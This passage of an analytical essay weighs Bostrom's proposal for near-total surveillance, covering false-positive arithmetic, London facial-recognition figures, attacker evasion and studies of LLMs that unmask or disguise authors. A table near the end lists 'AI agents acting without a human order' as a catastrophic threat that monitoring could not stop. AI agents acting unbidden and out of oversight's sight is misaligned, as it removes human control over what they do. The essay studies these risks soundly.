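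Reaching people quickly costs more than visiting them eventually. A police force needs about ten officers to keep one two-person team on duty around the clock. If a team drives at 40 kilometres an hour and has to arrive within five minutes, it can cover at most 35 square kilometres. Hong Kong could cover its 1,100 square kilometres of land with about 32 teams, or 320 officers, if roads were straight and emergencies never overlapped. British Columbia has fewer people but about 925,000 square kilometres of land, and would need more than 260,000 officers. Most of the province is empty and no government would try to cover all of it, but an attacker could choose the uncovered areas for that reason. Drones could arrive sooner and show officers more, but somebody would still have to stop the attacker.

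### Testing continuous monitoring

Police and intelligence agencies can already record public places, search the recordings in ordinary language and match faces on selected cameras. At current prices, a rich country could afford to have software examine a sparse sample of what its residents see and hear. Nobody has publicly shown that software can recognise preparations for an attack in continuous footage of ordinary life while raising few enough alerts for human reviewers to handle.

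The volunteer trial with mock attackers, described earlier, could measure this if the organisers gave every volunteer a body-worn camera. They should save the footage at full quality and run the same software on it at several frame rates and levels of detail, to find out how many more mock attacks it misses at cheaper settings. Some innocent volunteers should do things that resemble the mock attacks, such as brewing beer or culturing harmless bacteria. The organisers should also send real response teams to some of the alerts, without telling the teams which are genuine, and measure how long they take to respond.

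A thousand volunteers wearing cameras for a month would produce about 82 person-years of footage. The software would raise about 82 alerts if it averaged one per person a year, and about 4,300 if it averaged one a week. Worldwide, the first rate would require something like 770,000 reviewers and the second 40 million, and a month would be long enough to tell the two rates apart. Analysing all the footage once at full detail, with sound, would cost about $61,000 at Google's list price.

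## How many innocent people would be flagged

The number of innocent people a monitoring system flags depends on how many people it watches and how often it wrongly flags them, and hardly at all on how many attackers there are. When attackers are very rare, even a low error rate therefore produces far more false alarms than real ones. The base-rate fallacy is the easy mistake of ignoring how rare attackers are and assuming that anyone flagged by a 99 per cent accurate test is 99 per cent likely to be guilty.

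### One attacker in a million

Suppose a system watches eight billion people, of whom 8,000, or one in a million, are attackers. Over a year, it flags 99 per cent of the attackers and 0.1 per cent of the innocent people. These assumptions are generous, since nobody has shown that any system can recognise attackers this well. The system would flag 7,920 attackers and about eight million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 innocent people for every attacker.

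Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the same answer for one person. It tells us how likely somebody is to be an attacker once the system has flagged them:

probability of being an attacker, given a flag = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Here the top line is 0.99 × 0.000001, and the second term of the bottom line is 0.001 × 0.999999. The chance that a flagged person is an attacker is therefore about 0.00099, or one in 1,011. That is nearly 1,000 times the one-in-a-million chance before the flag, but the person is still almost certainly innocent.

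The rule is easier to use with odds, the ratio of attackers to innocent people. A flag multiplies the starting odds by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, a ratio of 990 here. Odds of one to a million become about one to 1,010.

### A hundred innocent people for each plotter

Bostrom thinks that in the "easy nukes" scenario, after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, though he does not recommend this. He also mentions a policy of locking up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has a more than 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. If those probabilities were right, there would be 99 innocent people for each attacker among those exactly at the threshold, and fewer among those above it.

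To reach a ratio of a hundred false alarms to each correct one, the system in the example could flag only 792,000 innocent people a year. That would require a false positive rate of just under 0.01 per cent, a tenth of the rate assumed above.

A tag that assessed its wearer once every waking hour would make 5,840 assessments a year. To flag fewer than one in 10,000 innocent people a year, it would have to be wrong in fewer than two of every 100 million assessments of innocent people. If it made an assessment every waking minute, the limit would be about three in ten billion. With an hourly error rate of one in a million, the tags would flag 47 million innocent people a year, or nearly 6,000 for each attacker.

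This calculation assumes that errors are spread randomly across people. In practice they would probably cluster, because someone who keeps bees or repairs old radios does the same odd-looking things every week. Clustering lowers the number of innocent people flagged each year, since a thousand false alarms about one beekeeper count as one person, but it is much worse for the people who are flagged repeatedly.

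### The attackers who get through

The system in the example also misses 80 attackers. Missing 80 people who could each destroy a city would be catastrophic, as would missing even one who could start a pandemic. To bring the expected number of misses below 0.1, the system would need a sensitivity above 99.998 per cent. Even then, the chance that at least one attacker got through would be roughly one in ten.

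Both errors depend on the number of attackers, but in opposite ways. The table uses a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent throughout, and a sensitivity of 99 per cent to calculate the ratio.

| Attackers among 8 billion people | Innocent people flagged per attacker caught | Sensitivity needed to keep expected misses below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,010 | 99.99875% |
| 800 | 10,100 | 99.9875% |
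| 80 | 101,000 | 99.875% |
| 8 | 1,010,000 | 98.75% |

Bostrom's figure of one in a million counts people who would attack if they could, a group he calls the "apocalyptic residual". The number preparing an attack in a given year might be much smaller, which would make near-perfect prevention easier but produce many more false alarms for each real plot detected. His case for monitoring can hold even if his estimate of the residual is far off, but predicting the rate of false alarms requires an accurate count.

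Surveillance software of this kind usually gives each case a score and flags those above a threshold that its operators choose. Raising the threshold reduces the number of innocent people flagged but misses attackers who score just below it, and lowering it does the reverse.

A simple model shows how sharply one error rate can rise as the other falls. Suppose the scores of attackers and innocent people follow bell curves of the same width, with the attackers' curve centred on a higher score. The example's two error rates determine the distance between the curves, and moving the threshold then gives these results.

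| Threshold | Innocent people flagged | Attackers missed | Innocent people per attacker caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 800,000 | about 360 | about 105 |
| As in the example | 8 million | 80 | 1,010 |
| Loose | about 920 million | 0.1 | about 115,000 |

Real scores would not follow these curves exactly, particularly at the extremes, so the numbers are only a guide. They still show that a system that looks good on both measures can fall far short of what Bostrom's argument needs. The strict threshold achieves the ratio that he thinks the public might accept, but it misses 360 attackers. Loosening it catches almost all of them, but leaves the police to deal with more than a tenth of humanity.

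Better software would move the two curves further apart and could reduce both errors at once, but a government would still face the trade-off with whatever software it has.

### Checking twice

The best reply to the base-rate objection is that no sensible system would act on a single test. Doctors often follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one, and Bostrom's freedom officers would similarly review whatever the software flagged.

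Suppose a second check has a sensitivity of 99 per cent and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the innocent people it examines. Of the eight million innocent people flagged by the first check, about 80,000 would remain, along with 7,841 of the attackers. The ratio of innocent people to attackers would fall from about 1,000 to one to about ten to one. A third check of the same quality would leave about 800 innocent people and 7,762 attackers, so about nine in ten of those still flagged would be attackers.

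Each extra check also misses some attackers. The total missed rises from 80 after the first check to 159 after the second and 238 after the third. Flagging anyone whom either of two systems flags, if both were as good as the first check, would instead miss fewer than one attacker on average but flag nearly 16 million innocent people.

All this assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that an innocent person wrongly flagged by the first check is no more likely than any other innocent person to be flagged by the second. That is often untrue, because whatever made the person look suspicious the first time is still there. For example, a microbiologist who grows dangerous bacteria for a living will look suspicious at every check.

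Suppose that a tenth of the eight million innocent people flagged do legitimate work of this kind, and that the second check wrongly confirms half of them but still clears 99 per cent of the others. It would then confirm 400,000 of the workers and 72,000 other people, or about 60 innocent people for each attacker instead of ten. If half of those flagged did such work, the ratio would be about 260 to one.

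An ordinary accuracy test could miss this problem. The 800,000 workers are only one in 10,000 of the world's population, so if the developers tested the second check on a random sample of the public, they would measure a false positive rate of almost exactly 1 per cent. To find the problem, they would have to test it on people whom the first check had already flagged.

A system that combines clues about one person can also go wrong by treating related clues as independent. Six independent clues, each ten times as common among attackers as among innocent people, would turn odds of one to a million into even odds. This is why a system that monitors somebody's purchases, movements and conversations might do much better than one that sees only a single act, even when attackers are very rare. But a laboratory job could produce all six clues. If one innocent person in 1,000 had such a job, the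 six clues together could be at most 1,000 times as common among attackers, and the odds would improve to one to a thousand at best.

A second check therefore helps most when it uses different information from the first. An officer could call the microbiologist's employer, much as a DNA supplier checks that a customer works for a real institution. This would clear most of the innocent workers, but also any attacker who worked there.

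Human reviewers are not necessarily independent of the software either. If it flags somebody as suspicious, an officer may start looking for reasons to agree. Police use of live facial recognition provides some evidence of this. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* points to a growing body of research suggesting that the technology changes whom officers find suspicious, and so weakens the protection that human review is supposed to provide.

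Shaun Thompson, a community worker in London, went through such a review after the cameras wrongly matched him with someone on a watch-list. According to the South East Londoner, officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded fingerprint scans and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. The documents were the kind of separate evidence that a second check needs, but the officers did not accept them.

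### A question or a cell

A false flag can take a few minutes or a few years of someone's life. If each of the eight million innocent people in the example had to answer questions for ten minutes, most would probably regard it as a nuisance. A year in prison would take more than 50,000 times as much of each person's time, and would harm them in other ways too. A ratio of 1,000 to one might be tolerable if flagged people were only questioned briefly, but if they were all imprisoned, eight million of them would be innocent.

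The flags would also accumulate. If 0.1 per cent of innocent people were flagged each year, and the errors fell at random, about 8 per cent would be flagged at least once in 80 years. The police would have to delete the record of each mistake, or it could become a reason to flag the same person again.

Someone who counted only lives might accept a much worse ratio than Bostrom's. If each plotter would otherwise kill a million people, imprisoning 1,010 innocent people to stop one plotter would prevent nearly 1,000 deaths for each innocent person in prison. So the base-rate objection alone cannot rule out monitoring for catastrophic attacks, though it can rule out monitoring for ordinary crimes, where each success prevents far less harm. But this comparison assumes that only prison would stop the plotter. If a home search would be enough, the government would not need to imprison any of the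 innocent people.

The milder steps in Bostrom's vignette greatly reduce the harm to innocent people, but attackers could also talk their way out at any step where an innocent person can. If questioning cleared one in five of the 7,920 attackers the software flagged, 1,584 would go free, about 20 times as many as the software missed.

In his citizen-review variant, at least ten of the hundred reviewers have to vote for an investigation. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of finding an innocent clip suspicious, only about one innocent clip in 29,000 would get ten votes. But the chances aren't independent, because all hundred people watch the same clip. An innocent clip that a fifth of the public would find suspicious would get at least ten votes 99.8 per cent of the time. The panel is therefore good at correcting software mistakes that people can easily see, but it does little to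 protect someone whose innocent behaviour looks bad to ordinary people.

### Facial recognition in London

London's police have published unusually detailed error figures for a working system. Their software converts the faces of passers-by into biometric data and compares them with a watch-list of about 17,000 people, compiled mainly from custody photographs, according to The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*. The software scores how alike two faces are, and the police set the minimum score for an alert. An officer in a control van receives the alerts, and colleagues nearby approach the person.

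The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment from 6 January to 16 October. The entries total about 4.65 million faces and 2,878 alerts, of which the police confirmed 17 as false. That is 0.6 per cent of alerts, or one for every 273,000 faces. About 50 more alerts are listed as true but unconfirmed. If all of these were false too, the share would be 2.3 per cent.

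From September 2024 to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers did not stop four of the ten people, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The police say they have never arrested anyone because of a false alert.

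Live facial recognition (LFR) used to be much less accurate. A report described in Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* found that, across the British forces using it, false alerts outnumbered true ones every year from 2017 to 2020. True alerts have outnumbered false ones every year since 2022. In London, the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025, according to the South East Londoner. Critics who still rely on the early trials are citing results from a system that the police no longer use.

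However, the share of false alerts is low largely because the base rate is high. The software correctly recognised somebody on the watch-list about once in every 1,600 faces, so such people are at least 600 times as common in these crowds as attackers are in the worked example. This is because the police choose busy places with a lot of crime and look for thousands of people at once.

When hardly anyone on the watchlist walks past the cameras, false alerts can outnumber correct ones, as they did in a trial at London's railway stations. By June 2026 the British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces and received one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter,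 2026) reports that the trial ended with more than half a million faces scanned, one false alert and no arrests.

The station system's rate of one mistake in half a million faces is at least as good as the Metropolitan Police's, although a single error is too few for a proper comparison. By that measure, either force could truthfully call its software extremely accurate, even though confirmed mistakes made up less than 1 per cent of the Metropolitan Police's alerts and the station system's only reported alert was a mistake. It is also possible that people on the list did walk through the station and the software failed to recognise them.

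Even the error rate of the Metropolitan Police's cameras would be far too high for continuous monitoring. If freedom tags assessed their wearers once an hour with that error rate, they would flag about 170 million innocent people a year, or more than 21,000 for each attacker. Reducing that to a hundred for each attacker would require an hourly error rate about 200 times lower.

The number of false alerts also depends on the length of the watch-list. A typical deployment uses a list of nearly 18,000 faces, and the software makes roughly five billion comparisons for each confirmed false alert. If every comparison carried the same risk, a list of a million people would produce about 200 false alerts per million faces scanned, compared with fewer than four now. Bostrom's list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to be at least that long.

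Some groups may also be wrongly flagged more often than others. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people falsely matched in 2024–25 were from black ethnic backgrounds. The police replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalances were not statistically significant. Whether they were significant depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If the share was 30 per cent and errors were equally likely for everyone, the chance of eight or more in ten would be about one in 600. If it was half, the chance would be about one in 18. Ten cases are too few to establish the size of any disparity, but they are enough to justify checking for one.

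### Recognising a person and judging an intention

A correct match can flag someone who has done nothing wrong. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged in London were not wanted for arrest. Some were on the watch-list because a court had placed restrictions on them, and the police wanted to check that they were complying. Reporters watching a deployment in Victoria saw officers question one such man briefly and let him go.

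In the 2026 record, about 52 per cent of alerts led to an arrest and 36 per cent to no action. The second group may include people who were not innocent, since officers may have failed to find some of them. But that 36 per cent is a better starting point than the 0.6 per cent of mistaken identities for estimating how often the cameras pick out someone who needs no police attention.

Watch-list matches are much easier to check than predictions of attacks, because officers can usually find out within minutes whether the person is the one in the photograph. If the police arrest somebody who has bought the ingredients for a weapon and written nothing down, they may never learn whether that person would have used it, because the arrest prevents the attack that would have shown the flag to be correct. Officials and the people arrested could disagree in good faith about whether many such arrests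 prevented attacks or were mistakes.

Other kinds of monitoring fall between these two tasks. An online service that scans private messages for child abuse images can compare each picture's digital fingerprint with those of images investigators have already identified, which is watch-list matching applied to files. To find new images, the software has to classify what a picture shows, which is how parents' bath-time photographs of their children came to be reported. To detect grooming, it has to predict where a conversation is heading.

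Debates about message scanning often concern the share of reports that turn out not to describe a crime. That share helps estimate how much police time the reports waste, but it is not a false positive rate. Suppose a service with 100 million users sends the police 100,000 reports in a year, each about a different person, and half of them concern nothing illegal. The service has wrongly reported 0.05 per cent of its users, although 50 per cent of its reports are wrong. A supporter of scanning could accurately quote the first figure, and an opponent the second.

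Schools that monitor pupils' accounts for signs of self-harm or planned violence rely much more on judgement, because a threat may be a joke, a song lyric or part of a story written for homework. The same software can be useful for detecting self-harm and nearly useless for detecting planned attacks, because attacks are much rarer. In a hypothetical group of a million pupils, 20,000 are considering self-harm and one is planning an attack. For each danger, the software detects 90 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other pupils. About two-thirds of its self-harm warnings would be correct, with 18,000 real cases and 9,800 false alarms. When looking for attackers, it would flag about 10,000 innocent pupils and probably the one who is planning an attack.

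These figures are invented, but the difference they illustrate is real, and it affects how good results from existing systems should be interpreted. Software that helps a school counsellor, or a detective looking for wanted people, may still be no good at finding a mass killer.

### Measuring both errors

A trial could establish whether the false positive rate is low enough, but it would have to be larger than the one proposed earlier. If the software flagged no innocent volunteer in that trial's 82 person-years of footage, the organisers could be 95 per cent confident only that its yearly rate was below about 3.6 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.01 per cent, they would need about 30,000 person-years of footage with no false flags, or more footage if there were a few. Analysing 30,000 person-years in full detail with sound would cost about $22 million at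 the list price, which is very little compared with the cost of watching a country.

The organisers would have to report separately on volunteers whose ordinary activities resemble preparations for an attack, such as chemists, farmers, pest controllers and novelists, and weight the results to match the population. They should also test each later check on people the earlier checks had flagged. Reporting the false-alarm rate per person per year would prevent a supplier from advertising a low rate per image or per minute.

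Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires knowing whom the system missed. The Metropolitan Police's record cannot show how many people on the watch-list passed the cameras unrecognised. For facial recognition, testers can measure this by adding volunteers to the list and having them walk past. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police have tested the technology with the National Physical Laboratory, an independent measurement institute, and that arrangement would be a good model for testing other kinds of monitoring.

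The mock attackers described earlier could serve the same purpose for a freedom tag, but only to a limited extent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the software would miss, on average, fewer than 0.1 of 8,000 attackers, the organisers would need about 240,000 independent mock attacks, and the software would have to catch every one.

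## Whether capable attackers could avoid detection

Anyone planning a mass killing would have a reason to hide from a monitoring system. They would know that it existed, might know roughly how it worked, and could change their behaviour to avoid detection. A detection rate measured on people who make no effort to hide would therefore probably be higher than the rate for real attackers.

### Screens, ciphers and careful people

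Encryption is the most familiar way to hide from surveillance. Bostrom accepts that encryption and anonymity tools make the future of online monitoring hard to predict, but he argues that physical surveillance would get round them. In his High-tech Panopticon scenario, cameras worn around people's necks would record everything they typed and everything on their screens, so the authorities could read messages without breaking the encryption.

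This seems right wherever the cameras reach, but cameras do not help against someone who plans alone and writes nothing down. Attackers no longer need an unbreakable cipher, but they do need to stay out of view or do only things that look ordinary.

The usual objection is that the most dangerous people are also the most careful. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026) suggested that people who had worked hard to stay anonymous were probably still safe from AI, and that the people newly at risk were those who had never thought themselves worth the cost of an investigation.

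Suppose that 7,200 of Bostrom's 8,000 attackers are careless and 800 are careful, and that a system catches 99.9 per cent of the careless ones but only half of the careful ones. It would miss about seven careless attackers and 400 careful ones. It would catch 95 per cent of attackers overall, but on the assumptions used earlier, the 407 it missed would leave about two-thirds of the original risk of devastation.

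The objection that capable attackers could avoid detection is stronger for attacks that require years of training, because the people who can carry them out can probably also plan around surveillance. In the "easy nukes" scenario, anyone with a battery and some glass can destroy a city. Many of those who try will be impulsive or incompetent, so surveillance that catches only the careless would still prevent many attacks.

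### What it costs to counter evasion

An attacker might try to stay outside the system's coverage. Bostrom's rule that people may take off their tags only where other sensors can watch them is meant to prevent this, but enforcing it means treating any unexplained gap as suspicious. Tags would also break, run out of power and lose their connection. If each of eight billion tags failed once every three years, there would be about 2.7 billion failures a year, or more than 300,000 for each of Bostrom's 8,000 attackers. Calling each wearer for ten minutes would take about 260,000 full-time staff, which is affordable. Sending two officers for two hours each time would take more than six million full-time officers. A storm or a power cut could also disconnect a whole district's tags at once, when the police were already busy. Giving everyone a second sensor would reduce the gaps but add to the system's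 cost.

Other attackers might act through other people, some of whom would not know what they were contributing to. Each person's part could look innocent, so the software would have to connect the actions of several people. This means examining people because of whom they know. If everyone has 100 contacts and no two people share any, following the links for three steps from one suspect reaches about a million people. Real contacts overlap, so the true number would be lower, but most of these people would still have nothing to do with the plot. But each accomplice might also make a mistake or talk to the police. If each of five people has an independent 20 per cent chance of giving the plot away, the chance that at least one does is 67 per cent.

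Attackers who stay within normal conduct are harder to counter. Someone whose job or hobby already involves the necessary skills and equipment may need to do very little that looks unusual. Operators could lower the threshold for an alert, but this would flag more innocent people with the same job or hobby. They could also have the software compare behaviour over months instead of days, which would mean storing more about everybody. A government could instead narrow what counts as normal, for example by requiring a licence and written records for certain work. This would make violations easier to notice but burden everyone who does the work honestly.

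Finally, an attacker could hold a position that the system exempts. Governments would be tempted to exempt ministers, intelligence officers, soldiers and the people who run the monitoring, and authorised laboratory staff might have a legitimate reason to handle the dangerous material. If one person in 1,000 were exempt, and the exempt were no more dangerous than anyone else, there would be eight attackers among them at Bostrom's rate of one in a million. Even if the system caught every other attacker, nearly a quarter of the original risk would remain on the earlier assumptions. Abolishing exemptions would close this gap, but the system would then record everything that weapons designers, judges and spies see at work, and an intruder who gained access to those recordings could do enormous damage.

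### Couriers and encrypted phones

Osama bin Laden evaded the United States for almost ten years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. His last hiding place, a walled compound in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad, had no telephone or internet connection, and he relied on a courier to carry his messages. The CIA identified the courier and traced him to the compound, where US forces killed bin Laden in May 2011.

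Osama bin Laden evaded agencies with vast resources for years by giving up electronic communication, even though they knew exactly whom they were looking for. But this made him depend on a courier who still had to travel, and who led the CIA to him. Bostrom could fairly reply that a freedom tag worn by the courier would have filmed bin Laden's face on the first visit. This assumes that Pakistan would have run such a system and shared the results. The case is also better evidence about running an organisation in hiding than about a lone attacker, who needs no courier.

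Criminals who need to talk to each other every day have relied on technology such as EncroChat, a company that sold phones modified to exchange encrypted messages, mostly to members of organised crime groups. According to OCCRP's *Encrochat Encrypted Phone Service Busts Result in 6.5K Arrests, €900M Seized* (2023), the investigation began in 2017, after the phones kept turning up in police operations. Infosecurity Magazine's *EncroChat Bust Leads to 6500 Arrests in Three Years* describes how French police found that some of the company's servers were in France and placed a device on them that could read the messages.

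Police began reading messages on 1 April 2020, according to Security Affairs. EncroChat discovered the intrusion on 13 June and urged its users to throw away their phones. The police took about three years to get in and kept their access for about ten weeks.

Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, counts more than 115 million conversations that police collected in that time, among an estimated 60,000 users, and 6,558 arrests over the following three years. That is about one arrest for every nine users, although some of those arrested may not have had an EncroChat phone. Only 197 of those arrested, or 3 per cent, were "high value targets". Eurojust does not say how many important users there were, so these figures do not show whether the police caught most of them or only a few.

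Criminals looking for another secure phone could buy one from Anom. The FBI secretly ran the service and received copies of the messages, which users learned only when police forces announced the operation in June 2021. Switching to a new tool can therefore make a criminal easier to watch, since few customers can check who controls the product they buy. But the police could not expect the same trick to work as well once it was public.

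The police adapted successfully in both operations, but they had time to. A drug trafficker who escapes this year will probably still be trafficking next year, so an investigation that takes three years can still succeed. Someone who plans one catastrophic attack may need to stay hidden only once. Eurojust says the intercepted messages helped prevent violent attacks and attempted murders, so police sometimes read them early enough to intervene. They could do this because thousands of criminals were using one company's phones. A person who bought no special equipment and confided in nobody would not have appeared in either operation.

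### AI that identifies authors

AI has recently become much better at working out who is behind an anonymous account, a task that used to require a skilled investigator. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent that could search the web then tried to identify the person from the summary. It correctly identified 226 people (67 per cent) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

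Lermen and colleagues think the agent mainly lowers the cost of unmasking people, because it uses the same clues a human investigator would. MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026) suggests that agents could give an unskilled worker the abilities of a team of trained intelligence analysts. A government that could once afford to unmask only its most important targets could try to unmask everyone who posted something threatening.

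Newer models can sometimes identify a text's author without searching. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 unpublished 150-word samples of her writing, and it named her every time, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026). The model could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this ability. Models had to name the author of a single text without web access, a list of candidates or other writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model tested, named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of 15,136 unpublished reviews that researchers had written anonymously for a machine learning conference in 2020. It also identified the username behind 31 per cent of recent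 Reddit comments, compared with 17 per cent for a model released less than two months earlier.

These averages combine very different results for people who write a lot in public and people who do not. Fable 5.2 was right 69 per cent of the time for Reddit users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the previous year, but only 2 per cent of the time for those with none. Lermen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they split people's film discussions into two profiles and tried to match them. At a setting where nine in ten guesses were correct, they matched 3.1 per cent of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1 per cent of those with ten or more. They also point out that people who link their forum account to LinkedIn may not have cared about anonymity.

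This research partly supports the critics. AI has made ordinary talkative people much easier to identify, but it has not been shown to work on people who are trying hard to stay hidden. Some attackers boast or threaten online before they act, and it would still be useful against them. The authorities would hardly need this kind of identification in Bostrom's full system, because the tag would already show who was typing. It would be more useful to a government that reads public posts but has no cameras on the people who write them.

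About 0.3 per cent of Fable 5.2's answers named the wrong person with a stated confidence of at least 80 per cent, which would be 3,000 wrong names for every million texts if the rate stayed the same. Lermen and colleagues calculate that if only one target in 10,000 had a match to find, one version of their matching method would still find at least 9 per cent of those matches, with nine in ten of its guesses correct. Their test is too small to establish this. To be that accurate, the software could name somebody wrongly for only about one in a million of the targets without a match, and the researchers tested about 5,000 such targets. Even if it made no errors on those 5,000, the true error rate could be as high as about one in 1,700, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, fewer than 2 per cent of its guesses would be correct.

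### AI that helps people hide

The same models can remove the clues that give people away. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, started with 53 interview transcripts whose speakers an AI agent had already identified. After ordinary software removed names and similar details, agents could still identify between 26 and 40 of the speakers, depending on which model ran the search. After a language model found and rewrote the revealing passages, the best versions of the method left between zero and seven speakers identifiable. They also kept about three-quarters of the information researchers would want from the interviews.

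An attacker with little published writing would benefit more from having an AI model disguise their style than a famous novelist would. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of various texts, then asked Claude Opus 5.5 who wrote them. The rewriting reduced Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments from 16.8 to 10.4 per cent. But of 34 stories by writers the model rated as very familiar, it identified the writer of 32 before the rewriting and still identified an average of 27.5 afterwards.

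Attackers can also use AI to make their writing look like someone else's. Opus 5.5 wrote two imitations each of Reddit users whom it knew well and had already identified from their real comments. For 45 per cent of these users, it later attributed at least one of the imitations to the person imitated. Investigators who relied on such a model could suspect someone who had not written the text.

Avoiding detection used to take patience and skill, which limited how many people could do it well. If AI supplies some of that skill, careful attackers may become a larger share of the total, while cheaper investigation exposes more of the careless ones. Neither study shows which effect is larger. Both concern text, and disguising a writing style would not hide a person's physical activity.

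### Deterring, displacing and stopping

A monitoring system can prevent an attack by leading the attacker to give up, diverting them to something else, or physically intervening. Criminologists call the first effect deterrence and the second displacement.

Deterrence through punishment depends on the chance of being caught and on how much the person minds the penalty. Suppose an extortionist values a ransom at ten units and would regard prison as a loss of 100. A chance of capture above 10 per cent should deter him. Someone who does not care about prison or death would not be deterred however likely capture was, which is why Bostrom does not rely on deterrence against the apocalyptic residual.

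Attackers who are not afraid of punishment may still worry about failing. If 99 of every 100 attempts fail, someone who expects only one chance has a reason to choose a different method, place or time. Good surveillance may therefore displace these people's attacks more often than it deters them.

Whether displacing attackers is a success depends on what they do instead. Suppose 100 attackers would each kill a million people, and the system stops 50 of them. If the other 50 switch to weapons that kill 100 people each, the death toll falls from 100 million to 5,000. If they find an equally deadly weapon that the system does not detect, or move to a country without monitoring, 50 million people still die.

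This also makes a working system hard to evaluate. If detected plots fell by half after its introduction, officials would probably say that it had deterred people, but attackers might instead have moved elsewhere or learned to avoid detection. Officials could look for increases in other kinds of attack and in neighbouring countries, but attacks on this scale are too rare to provide much data.

### Trials against determined opponents

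The trials proposed earlier would test evasion only if the organisers told the mock attackers how the system works, gave them money and months to prepare, and rewarded them for avoiding detection. Some attackers should have relevant professional skills, and some should hold positions that a real government would probably exempt from surveillance.

A single average detection rate would be misleading. Suppose the mock attackers tried 20 approaches equally often, and the system always detected 19 of them and never detected the other. The detection rate would be 95 per cent in the trial, but it could fall towards zero once real attackers learned which approach worked. The organisers should therefore report the result for each general kind of evasion, and judge the system mainly by the worst one. The details would have to stay secret because attackers could use them as instructions, so independent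 auditors would need full access to vouch for the published figures.

The trial should also run for several rounds, with both sides allowed to learn from the previous one. After every change to the software, the organisers would have to retest it on the innocent volunteers, because a change that catches last month's attackers might double the number of false alarms. They should record how long each fix takes. If the mock attackers found one new way to avoid detection every month and the operators needed three months to block each one, about three would be open at any time.

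Tests would support Bostrom's case only if several independent teams tried to evade detection and every route they tried failed, while false alarms stayed few enough for human reviewers to handle. A single reliable way to evade detection would rule out near-perfect prevention, unless the operators could find and block it before a real attacker had time to use it.

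## Which catastrophic threats monitoring could stop

Even a surveillance system that nobody could evade would stop only attacks that give the police something to notice in time. Bostrom's three questions about feasibility, which cover how long preparation takes, how visible it is and how closely it resembles innocent conduct, can be used to test particular threats. If a threat fails any one of these tests, the freedom tag would probably fail to stop it, however good the cameras were.

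### Time, visibility and innocent lookalikes

Monitoring can stop an attack only if the preparation lasts long enough for somebody to interrupt it. If an officer takes ten minutes to review an alert and a nearby team takes five minutes to arrive, as in the earlier calculations, the police cannot stop an attack that takes less than 15 minutes from the first suspicious act.

Long preparation also gives the software more chances to detect a plot. In a scenario Bostrom calls "moderately easy bio-doom", five semi-skilled people need a year to produce a biological agent that could kill billions after a single release. Suppose the software has a one in 1,000 chance each day of recognising what any one member is doing. Over the group's 1,825 person-days, it has an 84 per cent chance of recognising at least one of them. Against a lone attacker who needs a single afternoon, the chance is one in 1,000.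 The 84 per cent figure is too high, because software that fails to recognise an activity one day will often fail the next day for the same reason.

What monitoring can detect depends on where the sensors are. A tag films people's hands, screens and surroundings, but it doesn't record what a computer does after its user walks away.

The law partly determines whether preparing an attack looks different from innocent conduct. The survivors in "easy nukes" ban glass, so owning a window becomes a crime that a camera can detect at once. A government can always make attackers easier to distinguish by banning more ordinary activities, but it has to consider how much of ordinary life people would have to give up.

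The table shows the results of applying the tests to six threats, assuming that the attackers take no special care to hide and get no help from a government.

| Threat | Length of preparation | What a tag could observe | Innocent conduct that looks similar | Could population monitoring stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical attack by an outside group | Months or years | Purchases, experiments and conversations | Parts of it, but rarely the whole | Often, if the police act on what they learn |
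| The same attack by an authorised scientist | Perhaps days beyond normal work | Laboratory work, then the removal of material | Nearly everything until the material leaves the laboratory | Sometimes, but laboratory controls would do more |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Hours to months | What people type, but not what their software does | Authorised security testing | Sometimes, but computer logs would reveal more |
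| AI agents acting without a human order | Days or weeks | Almost nothing | Engineers running a routine test | No |
| Weapon usable within minutes | Minutes | The last few steps | Handling household objects | Hardly ever |
| Laboratory accident | None | Careless work, but not mistaken science | Careful work based on a wrong assumption | Rarely, and cameras in laboratories would be enough |

### Aum Shinrikyo

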